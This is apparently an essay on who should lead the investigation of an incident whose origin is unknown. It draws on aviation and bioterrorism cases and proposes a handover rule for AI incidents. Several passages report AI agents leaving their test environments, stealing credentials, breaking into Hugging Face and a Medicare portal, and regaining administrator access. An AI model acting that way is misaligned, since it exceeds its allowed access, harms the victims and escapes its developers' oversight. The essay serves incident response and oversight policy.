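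An AI version of the rule would need to name who decides, state the standard for the decision and let a second investigation continue. The Attorney General could decide for AI too, but the aviation rule works because the NTSB takes charge as soon as an airliner crashes, and the Attorney General only has to decide whether to change that. AI has no standing investigation board, so the Attorney General would have no chairman to consult, and no independent inquiry would be left to look for a fault once the FBI took over. Congress would have to create a body to lead AI investigations before it could write a rule for handing them to the FBI.

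Evidence is also easier to obtain in aviation. Divers and trawlers recovered more than 95 per cent of the TWA aircraft, and investigators could examine it without depending on Boeing's files. They did depend on the company for its internal studies, and even an honest company may not find a relevant document in its own files. The NTSB did not receive a Boeing study of heating in the centre wing tank until June 1999, almost three years after the crash (GAO, *Information Concerning Why a 1980 Aircraft Report Was Not Provided Earlier*, 1999). Boeing (1999) said that its civil aircraft division had not known about the study, which its military unit had prepared, and Grassley accepted that auditors had found no evidence of a conspiracy. Boeing's chairman also said that the study would not have changed the outcome.

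After an AI incident, nearly all the important evidence is of this kind, and the developer can delete it as a matter of routine. A duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to bind the developer and the operator directly, whereas the aviation rule binds the NTSB. Even a body that has the records may depend on the company to explain them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) describes concern that the NTSB relies heavily on experts from companies with a stake in its findings. An AI board would find this reliance harder to avoid, since few people outside the developers know the models well.

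The other 747s kept flying while the agencies argued, much as other copies of the grid company's agent would keep running. The FAA had the power to order repairs, and could act on a suspected fault without waiting for the NTSB or the FBI to finish. An AI rule should likewise separate the power to stop a model from the lead in the investigation, so that a change of lead does not interrupt a shutdown. An industry group's review of the world's transport aircraft found only 16 fuel tank explosions, so a few weeks' delay added little risk to any one flight. An AI shutdown would need to happen much sooner, because another copy of a misbehaving agent might act the same night.

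The statute also covers only two cases. The FBI leads if the circumstances suggest an intentional criminal act, and the NTSB leads if they do not. In principle, autonomous misbehaviour is a kind of fault, and safety investigators would be a sensible choice to study it. But it may look like a crime, as when an agent steals credentials and breaks into a company. The rule would therefore send many of the worst control incidents to the FBI, which would then look for a human culprit when there was none.

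An AI rule therefore needs a third branch. If the operator's and developer's records indicate that nobody directed the action, the lead should pass to the body responsible for examining the model, and the FBI should keep a smaller inquiry open in case the records are incomplete or altered. The standard of evidence for this handover should also be low. Investigators can rarely prove that no adversary was involved, so requiring proof could leave the FBI in the lead for months, as happened with TWA 800.

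## Disease outbreaks that might be deliberate: Oregon 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001

Safety investigators and the FBI both began work on TWA 800 within a day, because the explosion of an airliner is obvious. When somebody releases germs in secret, the police may not learn for months that there has been a crime. In *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement*, Butler, Cohen and colleagues (2002), who worked for the FBI and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, distinguish overt attacks from covert ones. In an overt attack, the attacker claims responsibility or the crime is obvious, so the police usually lead. The first sign of a covert attack may be a number of sick people, so health officials lead and look for the usual sources of infection. The police hear of it only if the health officials notice something odd and call them.

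### Oregon: one strain and no common food

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. Members of a nearby commune led by the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had contaminated restaurant salad bars. Health investigators did not conclude that the outbreak was deliberate.

According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, the illness came in two waves, and investigators traced most infections to 10 of the town's 36 restaurants. The bacteria from every restaurant had the same plasmid profile, a kind of genetic fingerprint, which suggested a single source. The bacteria also could not ferment dulcitol, a trait found in only 2 per cent of comparable strains. But the contaminated food was blue cheese dressing in one restaurant and lettuce or potato salad in others. The dry mix for the dressing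 was clean, so the bacteria had got in after the mix reached the kitchen.

Health officials preferred a natural explanation and suspected that infected kitchen staff had passed on the bacteria. This explained contamination inside the kitchens, but it did not explain well why ten of them had the same rare strain. It was still a reasonable first guess, because Salmonella outbreaks are common, investigators often fail to find the source, and nobody had claimed responsibility.

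There was also a possible motive. The county clerk had refused to register thousands of new voters from the commune, and she was among those who fell ill. But officials trained to look for poor kitchen hygiene don't usually collect evidence of motive. The epidemiologist Raina MacIntyre recalls in *How I know if an outbreak is ‘unnatural’* that people who raised the possibility of an attack, such as the congressman Jim Weaver, were ridiculed. Weaver's suspicion was correct, but a dispute is weak evidence of an attack on its own, because accidental food poisoning can also happen in a town in the middle of a bitter dispute.

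About a year after the outbreak, Rajneesh publicly accused other members of the commune of causing it and called for an investigation. The police then confirmed that members had caused it deliberately. Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2017), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Analysis Tools*, believe that nobody would ever have recognised the attack without his statement. They may well be right, since the health investigation had already reached a conclusion and the police had no reason to start their own. The people responsible could have tried again at any time in the year before he spoke.

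### Florida: from a stream to a crime scene

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals or their products, such as wool. By 2001, Florida had not had a human case since 1974, and the United States had not had a case of the inhaled form since 1976. The table follows the first case of October 2001.

| Date in 2001 | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
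| 2 October | A 63-year-old photo editor entered hospital with fever and confusion | A local specialist, Larry Bush, alerted the county health department |
| 4 October | The state laboratory confirmed anthrax | Health teams began work in Florida and North Carolina |
| 5 October | The patient died; a co-worker's nasal swab later proved positive | Took samples at the office |
| 6 October | There were anthrax spores in the office | Concluded that the contamination was intentional |
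| 8 October | More than 1,000 people had been exposed at work | Began giving out antibiotics and tested the building widely |
| 12 October | Further threats needed medical assessment | CDC posted a senior epidemiologist to the FBI |
| 15 October | An envelope at a Senate office building held anthrax and a threatening letter | Treated the site as a crime scene, with health officials giving technical help |

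On 4 October Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, told reporters that the case appeared to be isolated and mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream in North Carolina. Many listeners took the stream as a possible source, though it was an unlikely one for a lung infection. Thompson may have meant to calm people three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, but his remark gave the public a natural explanation before anyone had tested it.

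Health teams in Florida and North Carolina searched in parallel for the source of the first anthrax case of 2001. The patient had travelled to North Carolina shortly before he fell ill, and the team there looked for a natural source and a deliberate one at the same time (Maillard, Fischer and colleagues, 2002, *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax, Florida, 2001*). In Florida, investigators visited the places where he had been in the previous 60 days. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) reports that all 44 samples from outside his workplace were negative. Two of the first 12 from the office were positive, one from his keyboard and the other from his mailbox.

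The co-worker with the positive swab distributed the company's mail. It was very hard to see how a stream in another state could explain two cases of such a rare disease in one building. Colleagues then remembered that on 19 September the photo editor had held a sheet of paper with white powder on it close to his face. Investigators never recovered the letters, because the company's rubbish went to an incinerator.

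According to Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002), in *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, the team that identified intentional contamination on 6 October already included local police. Health officials had called them while the case could still have been natural because, according to Butler and colleagues, the disease was rare, it was a known potential weapon, and everyone was on the alert after 11 September. Telling the police early mattered more than guessing the cause correctly at first. But officials can't rely on everyone being on the alert, which also produces false alarms, such as the Pentagon's suspicion of Iraq in 1998.

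The lead seems to have passed to the FBI gradually. Police involvement grew sharply after the second case, and the Senate envelope made it clear that the FBI was in charge at that site. The health work continued throughout. The investigators offered antibiotics to 1,114 people connected with the Florida office, which was the right decision whoever had sent the letters.

By 20 November there had been 22 cases and five deaths nationwide, according to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*. Investigators took far longer to identify the sender than the origin. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists still doubt the case against him.

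### How doctors and detectives work together

Butler and colleagues explain why epidemiologists and detectives hinder each other. An epidemiologist collects data, forms a hypothesis and tests it, and the work has to satisfy other scientists. A detective collects evidence against a particular person, and that evidence has to withstand a defence lawyer's challenges. They also mean different things by "confidentiality". Doctors keep a patient's medical details private, while the police protect informants and the prosecution's case.

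In several of the anthrax investigations, a police officer or FBI agent and an epidemiologist interviewed people together, because a patient questioned separately by each may give conflicting statements that a court can refuse to admit. This also meant fewer interviews for people who were ill or frightened, and each interviewer noticed things the other might have missed. But a patient may not admit to illegal drug use in front of a police officer, so Butler and colleagues want the health official to conduct part of the interview alone with the patient.

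Even so, some communities distrust the police so much that even visible cooperation may keep people away from clinics, and critics have called such cooperation "destructive to public health efforts". This is a strong objection to having police at every outbreak, but a much weaker one when a rare germ has turned up in an office.

Health officials and the FBI need to agree on which signs justify calling each other. The signs listed in CDC guidance on tularemia, a bacterial disease that people can catch from rodents, are an unusual number or type of cases, and cases outside the usual areas in people who have not travelled. These signs do not prove an attack. After a call, the FBI works with CDC and other experts to assess whether the threat is credible, and health officials and the FBI may investigate jointly to find out whether there has been a crime.

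The police and health officials should each have a duty to call the other, as *Strengthening Biosecurity in Iraq* points out. The police may know that a group has been trying to buy bacteria, and health officials cannot look for a threat they have not been told about. In Iraq, the interior ministry investigated terrorism but had no history of working with the health ministry.

A threshold can also be a single fact about the germ. In 1996, staff at the laboratory of a large US medical center fell ill after eating pastries left in their break room. The germ, a type of *Shigella*, was uncommon in the country and matched the laboratory's stock, part of which was missing. That was enough to bring in the police, who identified a disgruntled former employee.

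**Sample custody.** Before 2001 most public health officials did not know how to maintain a chain of custody for samples, so their laboratory results could have been worthless in court. CDC and the FBI had already begun to solve this with the Laboratory Response Network, which links local, state and military laboratories. Its members all use the same test procedures, which makes it harder for a defence lawyer to challenge one laboratory's methods. The anthrax investigations showed that the network was useful but too small.

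Health officials can often inspect a place without the warrant that the police would need. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement: The Constitutional Challenge* warns that the police may not use this power to get round the constitution. If health officials gather information in a way that breaks the rules for criminal cases, prosecutors cannot use it, and a police inquiry that relies on it may lose the rest of its evidence too. The police also have trouble sharing information with health officials. In 2001 few health investigators had a secure telephone, and most had no security clearance.

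The same difficulty would arise with AI. If a scientific body could demand a developer's transcripts without a warrant and passed them to the FBI, which used them to prosecute the developer, a court might throw out the evidence, and the next developer would fight the demand. A law that creates such a body should therefore specify what the police may do with its files.

CDC and the FBI turned these lessons into written procedures. The 2006 edition of their *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook* aimed to identify the conflicts the two sides would meet and suggest solutions. The 2011 edition has sections on sharing information, joint threat assessments, joint interviews and dealing with the media. The first training courses reached 212 people in three states, according to *Readiness and Response*. Butler and colleagues repeat the adage that "an emergency is a bad time to begin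 exchanging business cards", and in 2001 field investigations went better where FBI offices and health departments already knew each other. Hardly any police forces have that kind of relationship with an AI developer's safety team.

### The Grunow-Finke score

Health officials deciding whether to suspect an attack can use a scoring system. The best known comes from the German specialists Grunow and Finke (2002), in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents*. It has 13 criteria. Either of two would settle the matter alone, while the other 11 together can only establish a degree of suspicion.

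| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The region | A biological risk (the political or military situation makes an attack plausible); a biological threat (somebody may have the means and the will) |
| The germ | Special features of the germ; unusual geographic distribution; high concentration in the environment |
| The epidemic | Unusual intensity or course; unusual route of transmission; unusual timing; unusually rapid spread; limitation to a particular population; unusual symptoms |
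| Conclusive | Identification of the germ as a biological warfare agent; proof that somebody released it as a weapon |

The investigator gives each of the 11 criteria 0 to 3 points, multiplies the points by a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for importance, and adds up the results. The maximum total is 54. A total of 0 to 17 means a deliberate release is "unlikely", 18 to 35 "doubtful", 36 to 50 "likely" and 51 to 54 "highly likely".

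Grunow and Finke developed the procedure for an outbreak of tularemia in Kosovo that began in October 1999, a few months after the war there. Local representatives and relief organisations had asked whether somebody had spread it deliberately. Some criteria favoured that idea, since the recent war scored for political risk and tularemia has a history as a weapon. But the pattern of the epidemic favoured a natural source. *Tularemia Outbreak Investigation in Kosovo* counted 327 confirmed cases in 21 of the 29 municipalities, too wide a spread to suggest a narrow target. It compared 46 affected households with 76 others and concluded that rodents had contaminated food or water. War damage and poor sanitation had allowed the rodents' disease to reach people who were returning to their homes.

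The verdict was that a deliberate release was "doubtful", the second of the four bands. That seems right, but the war raised the score because it made an attack more plausible, even though it also explained the natural outbreak. The table has no way to account for a fact that supports both explanations.

### How well the score works

Chen and colleagues found that the score had given the right answer for 8 of 13 past outbreaks. The 13 included Oregon, the anthrax letters and the outbreak in Kosovo. Its main weakness was low sensitivity, so it tended to miss outbreaks that people had caused. The paper also criticises the score as subjective and slow.

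They rank it below four rival systems on accuracy, but the comparison means little because the rivals were tested on so few outbreaks. One was right in 4 cases out of 6 and another in 2 out of 3, which is practically the same rate as the score's. The other two were each tested on a single outbreak and got it right. The score was tested on only 13 cases, so even if they were a random sample, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 82 per cent. People also scored many of these outbreaks already knowing the answer, which should have made the task easier.

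The low sensitivity is partly due to how the score is calculated. To be rated "likely", an outbreak needs 36 of 54 points, a weighted average of two out of three across the criteria. In the first week most of the facts are missing. If an investigator enters 0 where there is no information, the total will be low, and a rating of "unlikely" will reflect only the missing information. The score is therefore least reliable in the first week, when officials most need to know whether to call the police.

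The method's most disputed use concerns COVID-19. In 2024 Chen, MacIntyre and two colleagues used a modified version to score the virus, giving it 41 points out of 60, which they read as favouring an unnatural origin. They acknowledged that the score could not prove where the virus came from. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed in 2025.

There are good reasons to give that number little weight. Rapid spread and unusual features add points, but natural pandemics have them too. The 2009 swine flu appeared out of season in North America and spread worldwide. Evidence for a natural source, such as early cases near a market that sold live animals, cannot lower the score, because no criterion scores below zero. The raters agreed completely, but they came from one research group and read the same literature, so they could agree and still be wrong. Finally, "unnatural" covers both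 laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, which governments would respond to very differently.

An older case on Chen and colleagues' list has the same problem. In 1979 anthrax escaped by accident from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, so the outbreak was neither natural nor an attack. Vladan Radosavljević and a colleague published a system in 2016 that avoids this problem by scoring four possibilities: a natural outbreak of a familiar disease, a natural outbreak of a new or returning one, an accidental release and a deliberate one. Investigators answer 33 questions with 0, 1 or "not applicable", so a missing fact does not count as a no. The system's only published result, for a 2011 *E. coli* epidemic in Germany, was correct.

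### What a scored checklist for AI incidents would need

A similar checklist for AI incidents would need separate totals for attack, accident and autonomous misbehaviour. A single scale from "accident" to "attack" would have no category for an agent that nobody directed, and would probably place it near the attack end because it may have stolen credentials. Two high totals could also suggest that the incident had more than one origin.

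The most useful questions have answers that fit one origin much better than the others. A hidden instruction in the agent's input is strong evidence of an attack, and a wrong unit that fully explains the agent's commands is strong evidence of an accident. If the agent broke a written limit and a complete record of its input contains no outside instruction, that suggests autonomous misbehaviour. Machine speed should get almost no points, and the size of the harm should get none.

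A checklist should show which questions remain unanswered. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face could have answered questions about the intruder's actions, but not about the agents' instructions. A checklist that added up only the known answers would have wrongly favoured an attack. A better one would have shown that, say, only three of ten questions had answers, and that the most important ones were still blank. That result should prompt a call to every developer whose model might be involved, just as a rare germ prompts a call to the police.

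Calibration is harder, because the points have to be set by trying the checklist on cases whose origin is known. Perhaps ten AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 have a well-documented origin, and several of them come from one company's faulty test environments. Most are control incidents that developers found in their own records, so a checklist fitted to them might only be good for identifying developers' tests. Calibration would also need to use only what the responders knew on the first day. If the points depend on transcripts that arrived six weeks later, the checklist will look far more accurate than it would be in a real response.

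Researchers could create more cases by running agents in sealed networks. They could hide an instruction in some runs, enter a wrong setting in others, and collect runs in which an agent misbehaves without either. Responders could then score the logs without knowing the cause of each run. This would show how often they are right and which questions helped them. Such cases would be tidier than real ones, and the agents might behave differently in a test. But a few hundred of them would provide a firmer basis for the points than thirteen epidemics did for the Grunow-Finke score.

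## What the cases share: choosing a provisional leader and knowing when to hand over

Investigators recognised the Florida anthrax case as deliberate two days after the diagnosis, but health officials never recognised the Oregon outbreak as deliberate. The table compares these outbreaks with other cases in which responders had to act before they were sure of the origin. The time to correction runs from the first label until the people in charge dropped it.

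| Case | First label | True origin | Time to correction | What corrected it | Who led at first | Did the lead move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Attack by an unknown party | Autonomous misbehaviour | 4 days | Match with OpenAI's records | Hugging Face | Partly: OpenAI stopped the agents |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Software flaw | Autonomous misbehaviour | 9 days | Question from a minister's office | Services Australia | To the prime minister's department |
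| Saudi refinery, 2017 | Mechanical fault | Attack | 9 weeks | Second shutdown, then malicious files | Plant engineers | To security specialists |
| Illinois pump, 2011 | Russian intrusion | Accident | Under 2 weeks | Site visit and interviews | State intelligence centre | To a federal technical team |
| Pentagon, 1998 | Possibly Iraq | Attack by teenagers | Nearly a month | Tracing the connections | Pentagon and FBI | No |
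| TWA 800, 1996 | Bomb or missile | Accident | 16 months | Wreckage without blast damage | NTSB by law, FBI in practice | Back to the NTSB |
| Oregon, 1984 | Infected kitchen staff | Attack | About a year | Accusation by the commune's leader | Health officials | To the police |
| Florida anthrax, 2001 | Possible natural infection | Attack | 2 days | Spores in the victim's office | Health officials | Gradually to the FBI |
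| SolarWinds, 2020 | Attack | Attack | None needed | – | FBI, CISA and ODNI in parallel | No |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Attack | Attack | None needed | – | Anthropic | No |

Most of these cases are well known because somebody misread them, so the table can't be used to estimate how often a first label is wrong. It also leaves out incidents that the victims never noticed, such as break-ins during Anthropic's tests, because nobody gave those incidents a first label.

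Officials mistook accidents for attacks in Illinois and after the TWA crash. They mistook attacks for something innocent at the refinery, in Oregon and, for a few days, in Florida. One of the two control incidents was mistaken for a stranger's attack and the other for a software flaw. A government that always presumed an attack, or always presumed a fault, would have been wrong in several of these cases.

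In five of the eight misread cases, the deciding evidence or question came from outside the body that had chosen the label. The sources were another company, a minister's office, the security team of the refinery's part-owner, a federal team that visited the pump, and the commune's own leader. In the TWA case, the evidence was in a hangar that the FBI shared with the NTSB.

The Florida investigation was quick partly because its team included local police and looked for natural and deliberate sources at the same time. At the refinery and in Oregon, nobody had the task of looking for another cause. After the TWA crash, the NTSB had that task, but the FBI kept witnesses and documents from it.

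The harm from a wrong label depended on whether the cause was still active. In Illinois, the wrong label damaged the credibility of official warnings. At the refinery, the intruders kept running their programs for two more months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access to its package server while Hugging Face was still looking for an outside attacker.

### How one record can overturn the first guess

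Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose AI agents have broken into a company. On the first morning, its investigators put the probability of an attack at 70 per cent, an accident at 25 per cent and autonomous misbehaviour at 5 per cent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An AI developer then searches its own test records and finds the same commands, run at the same times with the same stolen passwords.

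Such a match would be very unlikely in an attack, because the thief would have had to pass through the developer's systems first. An accident could produce one, for example if a test had the wrong address in its settings, but most accidents do not begin in a developer's test. If an agent had strayed outside its test, a match would be likely but not certain, since transcripts can have gaps.

| Origin | Starting probability | Chance of a match if this is the origin | Product | New probability |
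|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 70% | 0.01 | 0.007 | 13% |
| Accident | 25% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 10% |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | 5% | 0.80 | 0.040 | 77% |

The products sum to 0.052, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The explanation that looked least likely in the morning is now by far the most likely.

The result is not very sensitive to the starting figures. An investigator who relied on Brennen's older incidents, nearly all of which involved no attacker, might start with probabilities of 5 per cent for an attack, 85 per cent for an accident and 10 per cent for misbehaviour. After the same match, the probability of misbehaviour would be 82 per cent, close to the first result.

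Now suppose the police lead the response and never ask a developer for its records. They read the victim's log and find that the intruder used stolen credentials. Say this happens in 60 per cent of attacks, 60 per cent of incidents of autonomous misbehaviour and 5 per cent of accidents. The discovery does not help distinguish an attack from misbehaviour, but it makes an accident very unlikely. The probability of an attack therefore rises from 70 to 91 per cent, and the probability of misbehaviour is 6 per cent. Although the police reasoned correctly from the evidence they collected, they are now more confident in the wrong answer.

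Asking developers takes only a few phone calls, and a match would lower the probability of an attack from 91 per cent to about 15, provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Investigators' excuse for not asking is that, on the starting figures, a request would produce a match only about one time in twenty, and an empty search would leave the probability at 73 per cent, almost where it began.

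### When to move the lead

An official needs more than a probability to decide when to act, because the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Let p be the probability that another body should be leading, W the harm from moving the lead wrongly, and D the harm from moving it late.

Moving the lead costs W only if the move is a mistake, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of moving is (1 − p)W. Leaving it in place costs D only if the other body should have had it, so the expected cost of waiting is pD. Moving is better when pD is greater than (1 − p)W. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

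p > W / (W + D)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so they need no particular unit. The costs below are invented too.

| Situation | W | D | Move the lead when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police are secretly watching an intruder, and the agent is off | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The agent is off, and there is no surveillance to protect | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Copies of the agent are still running elsewhere | 1 | 9 | 10% |

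When the probability of misbehaviour is 77 per cent, the police should hand over the lead if copies are still running or there is nothing to protect. They should keep it for now if a mistaken handover would ruin their surveillance.

Responders can lower both D and W. If they pause the other copies, D falls and they have more time to decide who should lead. If the first body keeps a small team on the case after a handover, as the NTSB may after an air crash, W falls because a mistake is easier to reverse.

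The same calculation works for any single step, often with a different answer. In the power grid example, suppose that pausing the agent's other copies would do 1 unit of harm and a second blackout would do 40. Pausing is worthwhile once the probability of misbehaviour passes about 2 per cent, well below the level at which anyone would take the lead away from the police.

Nobody will have reliable values for W and D during an incident, and it is hard to weigh a spy's escape against a hospital losing power. The formula also compares only two bodies. If the police hold the lead and the blackout was an accident, handing the lead to a body that studies AI models replaces one wrong leader with another. The formula is more useful before an incident, when officials have time to debate the values of W and D and put the resulting threshold into words. A threshold of 50 per cent becomes "more likely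 than not", and a much lower one becomes something like the aviation rule's "reasonably indicate".

### Four ways to lead while the origin is unknown

A government could put a security body in charge of every unexplained incident. The United States has been moving this way. An intelligence chief heads the White House task force, and the Justice Department has a separate one. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general's promise that AI technologies will not be "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". Security bodies can get warrants and know how to collect evidence for a court. But they also work in secret and look for a culprit, and suspicion of a hostile state led RAND's players towards the steps that are hardest to undo. This arrangement suits a country that expects most of its serious incidents to be attacks.

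Putting a civilian body in charge first fits the older record, in which hardly any incidents had an attacker. Engineers and developers may also talk more freely to officials who cannot prosecute them. The risk is that civilian investigators settle for the kind of cause they are trained to find, as officials in Oregon did with poor hygiene. A civilian lead therefore needs a duty to call the police on modest suspicion, and the police need to be willing to help without taking over.

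In most of the cases in the table, the lead began more or less with whoever heard first. This requires no planning, and somebody who knows the damaged system starts work at once. But who leads then depends on the discoverer's guess about what happened, as when OpenAI reported a break-in by its model to an Australian inbox for software flaws. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a better version, in which developers notify a single agency. This does not help if the developer doesn't know that its agent is involved, and OpenAI didn't know until 20 July.

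A joint team looks for every kind of cause from the start. That helped in Florida, and it would have suited the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI came to regard as a failure of alignment as much as of security. (Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend.) Security specialists alone would have missed the alignment failure. But a joint team is expensive, and the victim may have to wait if the agencies can't agree.

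A joint team with a named chair seems the best of the four options for a serious incident. The chair should come from the body whose early work, such as restoring service, containing the damage and warning others at risk, is the same whatever the origin, because that body has the least reason to prefer one explanation. In the United States this suggests CISA, although it is short of staff and has no seat on the White House task force. A small country or a minor incident may not justify a joint team, and a civilian lead with a duty to call the police would then be a reasonable substitute.

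### A handover rule

The cases suggest a rule with six provisions, which a government could adopt before an incident:

1. **One official decides who leads.** The rule names the office and a deputy. The official belongs to none of the bodies that might lead and has not championed the developer.
2. **The rule lists the evidence that moves the lead.** A hidden instruction, tampered weights or a login that its owner denies making moves it to the police. A broken part or wrong setting that explains all the harmful commands moves it to the sector's regulator. Records that contain the harmful actions and no instruction to take them move it to the body that examines AI models.
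3. **The lead expires.** The official reviews it after 6, 24 and 72 hours and then every week. Unless the official renews it in writing, with reasons, it returns to the chair of the joint team.
4. **A separate group tests the label.** Two or three people outside the lead's chain of command see the same evidence and ask for whatever records might prove the label wrong.
5. **Responders copy evidence for all three origins before they repair anything.** For an attack, they need logs and messages under a chain of custody. For an accident, they need settings, sensor readings and the damaged part. For autonomous misbehaviour, they need the model's weights, its instructions and its transcripts.
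6. **Reversible steps come first.** Responders pause agents before deleting them, isolate machines before wiping them, and warn other users before accusing anyone in public.

Other fields have partly tried the first two provisions. The aviation rule names a decider and a standard of evidence, but in the largest case since Congress passed the rule, the attacks of September 2001, the crime was obvious. The decider's own department also gains the lead, so the independence in the first provision is untried. Public health officials already use agreed signs to decide when to call the FBI. Nobody has tried moving the lead to a body that examines models, because no such body has the necessary powers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton's group is working on how industry and government should respond to incidents, so it could propose a body with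 those powers. In the Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan objected that the group lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her objection matters here because a rule that binds private companies needs a statute.

OpenAI's response in July shows why the fifth provision matters. Early that month, its responders opened a security incident over problems with the package server, closed the weak points they had found and rebuilt the server. According to OpenAI, this inadvertently cleared the agents' message board, the clearest sign that something other than a software flaw was at work. On 20 July, the responders settled the matter using files they had preserved from the agents' outside storage account. They later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage so investigators could still examine them. OpenAI has since conceded, Axios reported, that some early signals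 "could have triggered an earlier response".

Starting with reversible steps has worked at least twice. In 1998 the Pentagon repaired its computers and traced the intruders without publicly accusing Iraq, and in 2020 CISA had agencies disconnect the tainted software months before the White House named Russia. The US practices of October 2026 also recommend pausing similar agents, according to National Law Review. Fear may make it hard to start with reversible steps. Players in RAND's exercise told Smith and colleagues that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

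The fourth provision is mostly conjecture. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's account of its agents, but they arrived nine days after the credentials matched, when the emergency was largely over. Experiments on structured ways of weighing explanations have had mixed results. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a self-described early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests something close to this provision. An independent evaluator would get secure access to the evidence and the authority to refer the case to officials who can order safeguards. The developer's preliminary report would separate observations from inferences, rank the rival explanations, and record any disagreement among investigators. Experts would diagnose the incident and accountable officials would decide how to respond, which is a sensible division. But the plan starts inside a laboratory that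 already knows its model is involved, and the grid company's dispatcher would need a rule that works before any laboratory has responded.

The review times are a guess, but holding regular reviews is easier to defend, because they make somebody check what evidence still supports the label. With weekly reviews, an official would have had about eight chances between the Saudi refinery's two shutdowns to ask whether anyone had found the broken part.

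Governments could test the whole rule in drills, which NIST, NSA and CISA already advise organisations to run for control incidents. If the organisers hid the incident's origin from participants, the drills would show how long a handover takes and how often it goes to the wrong body. RAND says that future runs of its exercise may give players ready-made playbooks to criticise, and a handover rule would be a good one to include.

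### Objections

**Divided authority slows the response.** Some intrusions using the attack framework ARTEX reached privileged access in under three hours, before the first review would take place. In early December 2026 CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). The delay would be a decisive objection if responders had to wait for the official before disconnecting a machine, so the rule must let them act first. Operators can decide in advance which steps to take immediately, and the October practices advise them to write down intended responses to defined scenarios and automate their enforcement.

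The rule would still burden engineers who are busy restoring power, because the people testing the label will want records from them and some of those requests will lead nowhere. The group testing the label should therefore be small and have no power to veto the lead's decisions. A few hours of irritation are justified if they prevent an error like the refinery's, which lasted nine weeks.

**The decisive evidence may be secret.** An intelligence agency may have intercepted a foreign officer's order to attack the grid and be unwilling to reveal how. A developer may regard its transcripts as trade secrets. At least one member of the testing group should therefore have a security clearance before any incident. Few of the health investigators had one in 2001. The agency could also tell the group how confident it is, and which other explanations it has ruled out, without naming its source.

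*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests sharing information according to what each group needs it for. The public would learn that an inquiry is under way and who is conducting it, evaluators would see much more, and only people who need them would get details that could help someone repeat the harm. Any secrecy would have to be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later. If a foreign connection seemed plausible, governments would use a prearranged technical channel before accusing anyone in public. These are good precautions, but they cannot make secret evidence persuasive to a foreign government or to a company that has lost its business. A label that depends on such evidence should perhaps expire sooner than others, so that somebody has to look for confirmation that can be made public.

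**Developers may favour the label that suits them.** If an outside hacker caused the incident, the developer is a victim, and an accident is usually less embarrassing than a model that ignored its limits. The legal stakes are also high. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear answer on how to hold AI companies to account for their agents' break-ins. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects legal disputes to turn on how organisations establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. A company facing such disputes has a reason to describe events carefully from the first day.

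This is the strongest of the three objections, because the handover depends on records that the developer holds. The victim's logs provide a check on those records because the system on the receiving end writes its own log, as Mitiga's co-founder points out in TechRadar. If a developer's transcripts omit commands that appear in the victim's log, investigators know that the transcripts are incomplete.

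They can also weigh a developer's statement according to whom it blames. A developer would probably blame an outside hacker in many cases where there wasn't one, so that claim should move the probabilities only a little. A developer that blames its own agents, as OpenAI did on 21 July, has little reason to do so falsely. Neither precaution helps if the records are gone when somebody asks for them, so the duty to keep them has to begin on the day the agent starts work.
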